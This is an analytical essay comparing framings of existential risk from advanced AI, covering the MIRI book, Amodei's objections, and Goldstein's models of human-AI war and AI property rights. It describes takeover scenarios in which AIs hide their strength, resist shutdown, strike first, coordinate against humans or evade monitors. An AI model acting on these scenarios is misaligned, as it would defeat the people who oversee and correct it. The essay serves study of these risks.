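# Competing Framings of the Main Long-Run Risk from Advanced AI

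## Four answers to the question of what could go wrong

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Early computer scientists such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that machines might escape human control, and AI companies, governments and the United Nations now discuss the subject. Much of the public argument is about how likely a catastrophe is, but people who take the danger seriously also disagree about what the danger is. Some expect a contest between human and machine intelligence, and others expect people to lose control over systems they built. Still others fear a slow decline of human influence, or a rivalry between states that AI makes far more dangerous. Each of these is a framing, an account of who or what causes the main danger, how, and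 therefore what would prevent it.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction is the easy part of the definition, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that only premature extinction can count, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down. The harder part covers futures in which people survive. Greaves mentions a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a few survivors living at subsistence level and never rebuilding technological civilisation, and an oppressive world regime that advanced technology makes permanent.

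In all these cases, most of the loss comes after the event, across the whole future that people would otherwise have had. "Long-run" therefore describes how long the harm lasts, not when it begins. A world dictatorship founded next year that lasted ten thousand years would be a long-run catastrophe, unlike a severe recession in 2090 that passed within a decade.

Permanence is a difficult criterion to apply because nobody can observe it at the time. Greaves notes that someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain that the regime would last. One way around this is to judge an event by how much it lowers the expected value of the future. A takeover that was very likely to be permanent would then count as an existential catastrophe even if it later collapsed.

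The definition also has borderline cases. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count both near-extinction and a state in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices about their own destiny as failures to survive. They do not count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of private freedom, which they call "loss of control". Others would call permanent rule by machines a drastic loss even if people lived comfortably. Here, "loss of control" has its more usual, broader sense: a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect important AI systems.

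### Agents, goals and misalignment

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome, which is its goal. A taxi driver who finds the bridge closed and takes the tunnel is an agent, but the driver's printed map is not. The usual evidence that a system has a goal is that it tries another way when one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, whether or not it has feelings. Agency comes in degrees. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little of it, while a system that runs a purchasing department for a month has a good deal.

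Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, but those outputs are not always what the developers wanted. A similar problem arises when a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close. The manager wants satisfied customers, but the staff learn to get rid of difficult callers, even though nobody is malicious.

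Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A student who wants to become a surgeon and one who wants to open a surf shop both need money, good health and stable housing. Cappelen and colleagues take the idea from Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro and apply it to power, arguing that control of the Earth would help an AI system with whatever else it was trying to do.

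The thesis implies only that an agent has a reason to seek power. Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on how far ahead it plans, what else it cares about and how likely it is to succeed. Most people could use more money, for example, but do not steal it. Much of the dispute is about whether very capable AI would show similar restraint.

For decades this vocabulary applied mainly to hypothetical machines, but by December 2026 some of it fits products on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page describes a model that can work for days at a time, planning in stages, delegating to other AI agents and checking its own work. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Two organisations devoted to computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according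 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Models do less well on tasks where success cannot be checked automatically. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also appears to be speeding up its own development. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis). METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

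### The four framings in brief

One answer is that humans could lose a contest with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who hold this view expect superintelligence to have interests opposed to human ones and enough power to get its way, so they conclude that it should not be built.

Those who fear a loss of control attribute the risk to failures of engineering and supervision. They argue that developers do not know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, or how to verify which goals it has, and that commercial pressure leads them to deploy it anyway. In their view, better training, testing and oversight would prevent the catastrophe, provided developers waited for these before deploying.

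Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step decline of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people. It can happen without any AI seizing power. Employers, officials and audiences each make a sensible choice to use AI instead of people, until institutions no longer depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The remedy has to be found in those institutions.

In the rivalry framing, the danger comes from states. Advanced AI might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Each government therefore has reason to race for the lead or sabotage whoever is ahead, which could result in war, lasting domination or reckless development. In this framing, prevention depends on deterrence and diplomacy.

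Other people most fear a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize lasting power. Still others hold that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly enough for existing institutions to cope.

A framing is a claim about which danger is the main one, and people can hold it while granting that the others are real. In July 2026 the UN (2026) released the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel shared the worry about loss of control, and Rudaw reported that it saw no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. The panel also warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture", according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. The same article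 reports that the United States controls 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, which is where anyone worried about rivalry would start.

### Contest and loss of control

The contest and the loss of control are the easiest pair to confuse because both involve dangerous machines. In a contest, two parties have opposed interests and their relative power decides the outcome. In a loss of control, humans fail to build or supervise a system properly, which can happen without any prior struggle. Similarly, a family that made no mistake can lose its house to a richer neighbour who wants the land and wins every lawsuit, or a family can lose its house in a fire because someone left a pan on the stove.

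Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems could come into conflict with humans without hating anyone. Nearly every goal takes resources, and AI systems run on large amounts of scarce physical resources that humans also want. Humans also plan to stay in charge of the AI systems they create, which gives a system with its own goals a reason to resist. A harmless, indifferent system, such as one that flew off into space, wouldn't remove the risk for long, because AI companies would go back to work until they had a system they could use. Superintelligence may not be necessary for the risk to arise, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be formidable through their numbers if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

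Getting from conflicting goals to catastrophe requires a further assumption, that the AI side would gain more by taking what it wants than by trading for it. Opposed interests are common, and most parties who have them bargain because fighting harms both sides. The assumption becomes more plausible as the imbalance of power grows, which is why people who hold this framing put so much weight on superintelligence.

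People can lose control of an AI system without any conflict between two sides. For example, a company might train a system with an unintended goal that its tests miss, then give it access to money and computers because customers are waiting. By the time anyone notices the fault, too much depends on the system for anyone to withdraw it.

Both can end in AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. One can also turn into the other, as when a badly supervised system becomes an opponent by resisting people's attempts to switch it off. The distinction still matters for what to do beforehand. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on the goals of powerful AI for safety should try to cooperate with it, creating conditions under which it is content to coexist with people. Anyone who relies on oversight should work on preventing accidents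 and monitoring systems that may be misaligned. These recommendations conflict somewhat, since Cappelen and colleagues also argue that human attempts at control are one of the things that set AI systems against people.

### Five questions

Most accounts of AI catastrophe include a view of who or what is to blame, how it happens and when, but they tend to state only one or two of these explicitly. Readers can identify the rest by asking five questions.

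1. Who or what ends up with power? It may be AI systems, a state or a handful of people. It may also be nobody in particular, if institutions carry on without responding to anyone.

2. What goals must AI systems have? A contest requires goals that conflict with human interests. Gradual disempowerment requires hardly anything of the kind, because AI that merely does its job well and cheaply is enough.

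3. How far must they act as unified agents? A single system with a single plan is a stronger assumption than many copies that manage to coordinate, and much stronger than millions of separate tools whose combined effect nobody planned.

4. Would the catastrophe still happen if every AI did what its operator wanted? Perfect obedience would remove most of the danger in a loss of control. It would not keep two governments with obedient weapons from going to war, or stop a firm from replacing its staff.

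5. How fast does it come, and when is it irreversible? These can come apart. A decline that takes fifty years may pass its point of no return in the tenth, since, as Cappelen and colleagues observe, the more deeply people build AI into their private lives, culture and economy, the harder further development becomes to resist.

People probably disagree most sharply about the fourth question. Someone who answers no has good reason to put nearly all available money into research on making AI do what its operators intend. Someone who answers yes will see that research as incomplete, and may worry that it makes AI more useful to the wrong operator.

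### What a pause would achieve

People who support a pause in the development of more powerful AI can want quite different things from it. If the danger is a contest that humans would lose to any sufficiently superior intelligence, a five-year pause postpones the defeat by five years, and only a ban with no end date would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans that would have to hold for thousands of years, and conclude that such a ban must be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties have no incentive to abandon it. They see serious obstacles, including the fuzzy line between permitted and forbidden systems. The Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, is a partial precedent, but no precedent has shaped a technology for anything like a thousand years.

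If the danger is a loss of control, the value of a pause depends on what researchers accomplish during it, and the pause can end once they know how to build and supervise the next generation of systems. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would find the same pause poorly targeted, because it would stop companies from training new models but leave them free to keep replacing people with the models they have. Rules about where AI may take over human work would address that worry more directly.

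If the main risk is rivalry, the value of a pause depends almost entirely on who else stops. Cappelen and colleagues describe a trap in which each developer stands to gain vast rewards while everyone shares the risk, and if one party stops, its rivals carry on. A government that paused alone might hand them the lead. A joint pause is more attractive if each side can check on the other. The hardware makes this somewhat easier, because training large models takes specialised chips that are scarce, hard to manufacture and possible to monitor.

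The framings also differ in how a pause might come about. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents as one route to a ban. An accident could convince governments of the danger and give them an obvious point to agree on, provided that AI clearly caused it and no small fix would have prevented it. A botched system that escapes supervision might cause such an accident. A slow loss of human influence probably would not, because it would involve no single, visible disaster.

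## A contest between human and machine intelligence: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, every human being will die. The warning applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", as Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, puts it. According to the description on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page, AIs will develop goals that set them against people, and the "contest wouldn't even be close."

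### Older versions of the idea

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

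Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, was gloomier. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. That period ended in 2023, but another of his predictions has held up better. He expected governments to keep pursuing the technology even if they understood and feared the danger, because every improvement in automation brings an advantage, and a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

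The best-known image of the contest comes from AI researcher Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Because humans are more intelligent, gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do with the forests, even though humans are physically weaker and few of them wish gorillas any harm. But the comparison leaves out the important fact that gorillas did not build humans, choose what humans would want or test them first.

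In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, turned the picture into an argument whose premises could be disputed one at a time. He called it the "second species" argument: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and so the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same argument, but they are much more confident of each premise than Ngo was, and they expect extinction, whereas Ngo wrote of losing control.

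### The argument step by step

MIRI's *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky, Soares and four colleagues published on the institute's website in February 2025, reaches the book's conclusion by much the same argument. It argues that developers grow AI through training rather than design it, and that training produces goals nobody chose. A much more capable mind with such goals, it concludes, would compete with humans for the resources they live on and win.

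"Growing" is a fair word for how developers make a language model. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, give it text to predict or tasks to complete, and use an algorithm to adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the network can write working software, although nobody wrote the rules it follows. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* point out that such systems, though they are code running on computers, violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

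Few people dispute that training an AI is closer to growing something than to building it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the same in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). People disagree about how much follows from this. Farmers do not design wheat, but they know fairly well what will come up. The rest of the argument holds only if developers can neither see nor correct what a system is after. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers can now identify tens of millions of features inside Claude, patterns that correspond to ideas a person would recognise, and can change its behaviour by activating some of them. MIRI doubts that such tools will be enough, because it thinks the planning that makes an AI useful would also make it dangerous, which leaves developers no separate faulty part to find. It also argues that training out unwanted thoughts may only teach the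 system to have them where developers are not monitoring.

The second step has two parts, and the first is that very capable AI will pursue goals at all. MIRI argues that finishing a long task despite surprises takes the persistence characteristic of an agent, and that Stockfish, the leading chess program, already shows this persistence in its play. Companies want AI that can run long projects, so they are selecting for it. Some models now on sale work for days at a time, which fits this part of the argument well.

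The other part of the argument is that the goals will be the wrong ones. MIRI supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, but people ended up with other drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training likewise rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A shop assistant who loves helping customers and one who loves commission act alike until a customer asks whether the shop next door is cheaper. Tests may not distinguish an AI with the right goals from one with the wrong goals either, since a system that meant to seize power later would have every reason to behave well until it could.

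The evolutionary comparison gives MIRI's argument less support than it needs. Developers can, to some extent, look inside a model, choose its training data and retrain it after finding a fault, none of which was possible in natural selection. People do not try to maximise their number of descendants, but most still love their children, so a good deal of what evolution favoured survived, though in distorted form. For extinction to follow, an AI's goals must not only differ from what its developers intended but also leave no room for people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by a research group that studies such arguments, judges this line of reasoning "suggestive but not watertight". What goals trained models have is partly an empirical question, and the research on loss of control bears on it most directly.

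MIRI gives three reasons why people would die if a superintelligence had a goal nobody intended, even if it had no malice toward them. Almost everything humans need, from sunlight to the atoms in their bodies, has other uses. Humans are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And an AI that ignored people might fill Earth with machinery whose waste heat made the planet uninhabitable within months.

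This step assumes that the AI's goals can never be fully satisfied. An AI that wanted one theorem proved might prove it and stop. MIRI answers that more power and resources would nearly always improve its chances of success, but that matters only to a system that cares about very small improvements. An AI that controlled the solar system could also spare humanity and give up very little, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

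An AI would have to care about people at least slightly to spare them, even if doing so took few resources. Builders do not reroute a road around an anthill, even when the detour would cost little, because they gain nothing from it. Caring slightly is a much lower bar than having exactly the right values, and I think this is where the argument is most vulnerable, because Yudkowsky and Soares have to maintain that developers will fail to meet even that bar.

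The last step in the argument is that the AI wins. MIRI imagines the AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects the AI to beat humanity because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

MIRI also borrows Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard on which the machine looks further ahead. The comparison favors the machine in one respect, because chess players start with the same pieces. Even a modest player can beat Stockfish with enough extra material, and humans would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Experiments also take time, and MIRI concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster would not mean inventing ten thousand times faster. But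 it expects a superintelligence to get around the delays by planning carefully and by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test and multiply quickly. MIRI also expects the AI to hide its strength until it could strike decisively.

Amodei largely accepts this step. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with fifty million minds more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as their human opponents. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He and MIRI agree more about who would win a fight than about whether one would happen.

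The book gives unusually definite answers to the five questions in the previous section. A superintelligence ends up with the power, and the company or country that built it dies with everyone else. Nearly any goal is dangerous unless it includes human welfare. The AI must act as a highly unified agent. Obedient AI would avert the catastrophe, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obedient. The point of no return comes when somebody builds the superintelligence, perhaps before anyone notices anything wrong.

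Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely, so they want governments to stop development everywhere. MIRI's first request is for an "off switch", meaning the ability for governments to shut down frontier development if they decide to. This would require tracking hardware, monitoring projects and agreeing on who gives the order.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to quoting a single probability of doom, because a person who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe would give the same number as one who thinks it can but won't.

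Hostile reviewers complained mainly about the evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the book's case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also find little evidence in the book for the claim in its title. They run an AI company and so have a stake in the debate, but the theory is indeed hard to test. Bad behaviour by an AI would support it, but good behaviour would be only weak evidence against it, because the AI may only be waiting. Researchers can still check individual steps, for example by training a model towards one goal and seeing whether it acquires another. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a more sympathetic reader who has made grants for AI safety work, contrasts MIRI's certainty with the doubts he shares with most people in the field.

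### Does the argument need a single-minded machine?

Amodei's main objection is to the second step. As he presents the pessimists' case, developers train a model on many tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general and later seeks it at humanity's expense. He thinks the pessimists mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He says they assume that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", while Anthropic's researchers have found something much messier.

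Models first learn from an enormous body of human writing. According to Amodei, this gives them a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. Later training mostly selects among these personas and does much less to install a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. A hospital manager who has to cut waiting times could turn patients away, but most managers would never consider this because their character also guides how they pursue the target.

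Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers describe an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would produce much the same outcome. Most of its wants would level off, meaning that past some point, getting more would add almost nothing. The AI would then put nearly all its remaining resources into whichever want levelled off last. Similarly, someone who wants a warm house, a good dinner and as much money as possible will put all their effort into making money once the house is warm and dinner is over.

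This answers the charge of single-mindedness fairly well for an AI that ranks outcomes and pursues the best available. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's point that training can shape an AI's methods. A settled unwillingness to deceive people limits how an AI pursues its goals, and that limit continues to apply however much the AI achieves. Defenders of the book respond that power is useful to an agent with principles too, and that the psychological complexity of present models may disappear as they become more capable. The disagreement is therefore about whether a character acquired in training survives large increases in ability. Humans are some evidence that it can, since clever people are not noticeably less scrupulous than others, but the range of human ability is narrow compared with the increases expected in AI.

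Amodei still holds what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic view, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and destructive. A model might absorb the plots of science fiction about rebellious machines, decide that humans deserve extinction for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. None of these requires a general drive for power. If many separate things might go wrong, developers can look for them and fix them one at a time, so Amodei proposes better training, inspection of models' internals, monitoring, and laws that make companies disclose what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, see no value in fixing faults one at a time if the first serious failure kills everyone.

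### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive the contest. They reduce the case for doom to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects people to survive has to say which premise fails and how. Cappelen and colleagues find four main "survival stories".

In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard, perhaps because intelligence is a bundle of separate skills rather than one quantity that can keep rising. Even so, an AI with ordinary human thoughts would be formidable if it had them a trillion times faster. In mathematics, a plateau below the best human specialists is no longer believable after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and announced in November 2026, so any ceiling there must be above them. In a cultural plateau, humanity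 bans the dangerous research, which is the outcome MIRI is working for.

In the other two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful. In one of them, alignment, its goals give it no reason to destroy people. The AI does not have to be morally perfect for this, but companies will build AI workers to help them beat other firms, so the AIs will inherit existing human conflicts. Cappelen and colleagues also consider odder versions in which AIs take control of the Earth and leave people in something like a wildlife refuge, or people escape to planets that suit them but not machines.

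In the oversight scenario, the AI wants to destroy humanity, but people can always detect this and switch it off. The precautions would have to keep working for a very long time, since Cappelen and colleagues think in terms of a few thousand years. Oversight with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fatal failure each year would probably get humanity through a century, but the chance of surviving three thousand years would be about 5%. AI could help improve the precautions, but they might not improve as fast as the danger grows, and a long safe period would encourage developers to build something more powerful.

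Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster requires the holes in every slice to line up. The chance of destruction is then the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the total risk is about 6%. MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes no aggressive government response, which largely removes the ban as a layer, so the other three must each fail with a probability of about 97% on average. Believing that takes great confidence, but so does putting the total risk below one in a thousand, which requires the four layers to have an average chance of failure under 18%. Cappelen and colleagues direct this point about confidence at optimists, but I think it applies to both camps.

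### Would many AIs act as one side?

A contest between human and machine intelligence suggests two sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a single superintelligence that outclasses everything else, so it needs no allies and can be a side by itself. If there are millions of AIs of comparable ability, the contest framing also requires an explanation of why they would unite against humans instead of opposing one another.

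In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sketches how AIs might come to fight humans. They could begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them. They might then pool money in digital currencies and make joint decisions through online polls, and later set up AI police forces for mutual protection, funded by taxes. They may not need that much organisation to go to war. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AIs could fight a guerrilla campaign inside an existing country, particularly one with weak institutions.

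Amodei has a different reason for doubting that AIs would keep one another in check. AI companies use similar training methods, and their systems may come from only a handful of underlying models, so many of them could go wrong in the same way at the same time. Even a small minority of misaligned AIs could do great damage if the available weapons favoured attack over defence.

But AIs that share a fault don't necessarily share an aim. Two copies of a model are natural allies if both want the world to be a certain way, but rivals if each wants its own task to succeed regardless of the harm to others. Correlated failure gives humans many dangerous AIs at once, but those AIs form a united opponent only if they want the same kind of world. AIs that work for competing firms or hostile governments may also have more in common with their employers than with each other. Goldstein suggests encouraging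 this by building AIs with varied architectures and giving each a strong attachment to a particular human state.

Division among AIs might not protect humans, though. Humans are divided too, and their wars in eastern Congo harmed the gorillas there.

### War as a failed bargain

The book treats a conflict of interest as almost enough to cause a fight. Political scientists who study war tend to find fighting harder to explain. James Fearon's 1995 account of the puzzle is the standard one. Because war destroys things, there should always be some division of the spoils that both sides prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on one.

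Suppose humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 1. Humans would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy value worth cH to them and cA to the AIs. Fighting is then worth p − cH to humans and 1 − p − cA to the AIs, so humans will accept any share above p − cH and the AIs will concede up to p + cA. Both sides prefer peace when the human share is between those two values. If p is 0.6 and cH and cA are both 0.1, that range is 0.5 to 0.7. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

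Goldstein uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys a fraction d of everything and the winner takes what is left. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both do at least as well under any peaceful split that gives each at least 0.4. The range of possible deals is as wide as the fraction war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

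Goldstein applies the model to AIs that have conflicting goals, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks humans and these AIs would be unusually bad at reaching a deal, partly because they would disagree about who would win a war. Suppose humans put their own chance of winning at 0.8, the AIs put the humans' chance at 0.4, and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. Humans would then demand at least 0.7 and the AIs would offer them at most 0.5, so no deal would be possible. Such disagreements are likely because no war of this kind has ever happened and scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory. Many humans might also refuse to believe that they could bargain with an AI. If a superintelligence concealed its strength, as MIRI predicts, a deal would be even less likely, because people would not make an offer to an opponent they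 did not know they had.

The other obstacle is that AI is getting stronger, so a deal that reflects the current balance of power may not last, even if both sides know the odds exactly. If p in the first example falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after one period, the AIs would from then on rather fight than concede more than p + cA, so humans can expect at most 0.2.

Now suppose the parties look eleven periods ahead. A war today settles the division for all eleven periods, and the damage lasts throughout. Fighting now is worth 0.5 to humans in each period, or 5.5 in total. In peace, they can get at most 1 (everything) in the first period and 0.2 in each of the next ten, or 3 in total, so humans do better to attack while they are still strong.

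The attack is wasteful. If the two sides could fix the human share at 0.6 for all eleven periods, humans would get 6.6 and the AIs 4.4, compared with 5.5 and 3.3 from war. Both would prefer this agreement, but the AIs cannot commit to it. Humans know in advance that the AIs will want to renegotiate once they are stronger. The AIs can follow the same reasoning and may strike first because they expect an attack.

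In this example, whether peace can be worth as much to humans as war depends on how far p falls. If p fell only to 0.35, a generous enough peace would be worth exactly as much as war, and with any smaller fall it would be worth more. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability, which leave no time to adjust the terms of peace, and suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting AI's role in improving AI. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting before a rival could grow stronger, and the equivalent against AI might be a mass shutdown.

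Some of the most obvious things for humans and AIs to negotiate over would shift the balance of power between them. AIs would grow stronger if humans let them improve themselves, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch. A compromise on either would be hard to keep, because whichever side gained from it could then ask for more. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want avoids this problem drastically, by acting before the opponent exists. Humans would be certain to win at that stage, but they would give up whatever good the technology would have done.

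If war broke out, it might also be hard to contain. Human armies limit their wars partly by sparing each other's cities and civilians, and each side can retaliate if the other stops doing so. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare, and that their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. His remedies include a territory for AIs, possibly in Antarctica, to give both sides a border to respect, and a published list of equivalent targets that matches each human city to a particular cluster of computers.

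### Property and contracts for AI

If war comes from a failure to make credible bargains, one remedy is to make bargains more credible, which is largely what contract law is for. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) therefore proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Nonhuman entities such as corporations already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

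Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If peace is worth 3 to each side, mutual attack 1 to each, and a one-sided attack 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, then attacking yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one.

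Salib and Goldstein reject two other legal remedies that look simpler. Threatening to punish AIs that misbehave adds little if they already expect to be shut down. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily faces the commitment problem, because nobody can credibly promise to respect it as AIs grow more powerful. Such a right would also help one side only by hurting the other. Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other would work either, for similar reasons and because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

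They expect a very large number of small deals to work. Humans might supply computing power for an AI to use as it liked, in return for a cure for a cancer. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. Each deal leaves both sides a little richer, and war would forfeit the gains from billions more. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4 is no longer attractive. Attacking a hostile one still is, because it yields 1 instead of 0. Trade turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which each side will keep the peace as long as it expects the other to.

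In the bargaining model, war would end trade, so the AIs would also lose whatever they gain from trading. In the eleven-period example, if trade were worth at least 0.25 to the AIs in every later period, they would concede up to 0.45 to keep it going, and humans would no longer gain by attacking. Since 0.25 is a quarter of all the resources in dispute, humans would have to remain valuable trading partners.

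Salib and Goldstein think humans and AIs might still gain from trade, even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce a hundred designs or make ten repairs in an hour, while a human can produce one design or make one repair. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, and the human gives up only one. If the AI trades five designs for a repair, it has five more designs than if it had made the repair itself, and the human has four more than if they had spent the hour designing. The AI's time can become so valuable that it gains by leaving some work to people who are worse at it.

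MIRI uses the example of horses to reject the reassurance that comparative advantage would keep AI trading with humans. When cars arrived, people replaced their horses and turned the surplus into glue rather than go on trading with them. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade benefits parties who have already decided to leave each other's property alone, but not that it benefits them more than taking the property would. A human who makes repairs for an AI also needs land, food and energy. If the AI could use those to run machines that made more repairs, it would gain by getting rid of its trading partner.

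A far stronger party need not honour its contracts unless it still has something to gain by doing so. Ordinary people can hold a large company to its promises because a state stronger than the company enforces court rulings. If AI became stronger than the state, that enforcement would disappear. Similarly, in the bargaining model, humans can obtain at most 0.02 in peace when p and the AIs' cost of fighting are both 0.01. Goldstein accepts that this limit applies to the model as a whole. Humans who step on anthills do not bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing in the conflict. AI rights are therefore a proposal for the period when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous and humans are strong enough to be worth dealing with, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be short.

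Salib and Goldstein do not present the rights as a complete solution. They also discuss further duties that the law might impose on AIs, which would be easier to enforce against AIs with property to lose. But Goldstein's own analysis of power shifts highlights a problem with letting AIs own property. They could save, invest and buy more computing power, so the right that gives them a reason to keep the peace could also make them stronger each year. Whether this made humans safer would depend on whether the AIs' stake in trade grew faster than their ability to do without it.

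## Loss of control: Carlsmith's six premises and the evidence of 2026

Contracts and property rights are meant to deal with AI that already has goals of its own. People who fear a loss of control worry more about the earlier stage, when a company is still training a system and deciding whether to release it.

Official definitions of loss of control vary, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) show in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act covers any risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that the systems be outside anyone's control and that nobody can see how to regain it. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from passive loss,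 in which people stop supervising them properly.

Passive loss of control has no sharp boundary with gradual disempowerment. The best-known argument about active loss is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written when Carlsmith was a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. He points out that a capable AI system that wanted power would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike the damage from an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does nothing to resist the cleanup.

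### The six premises

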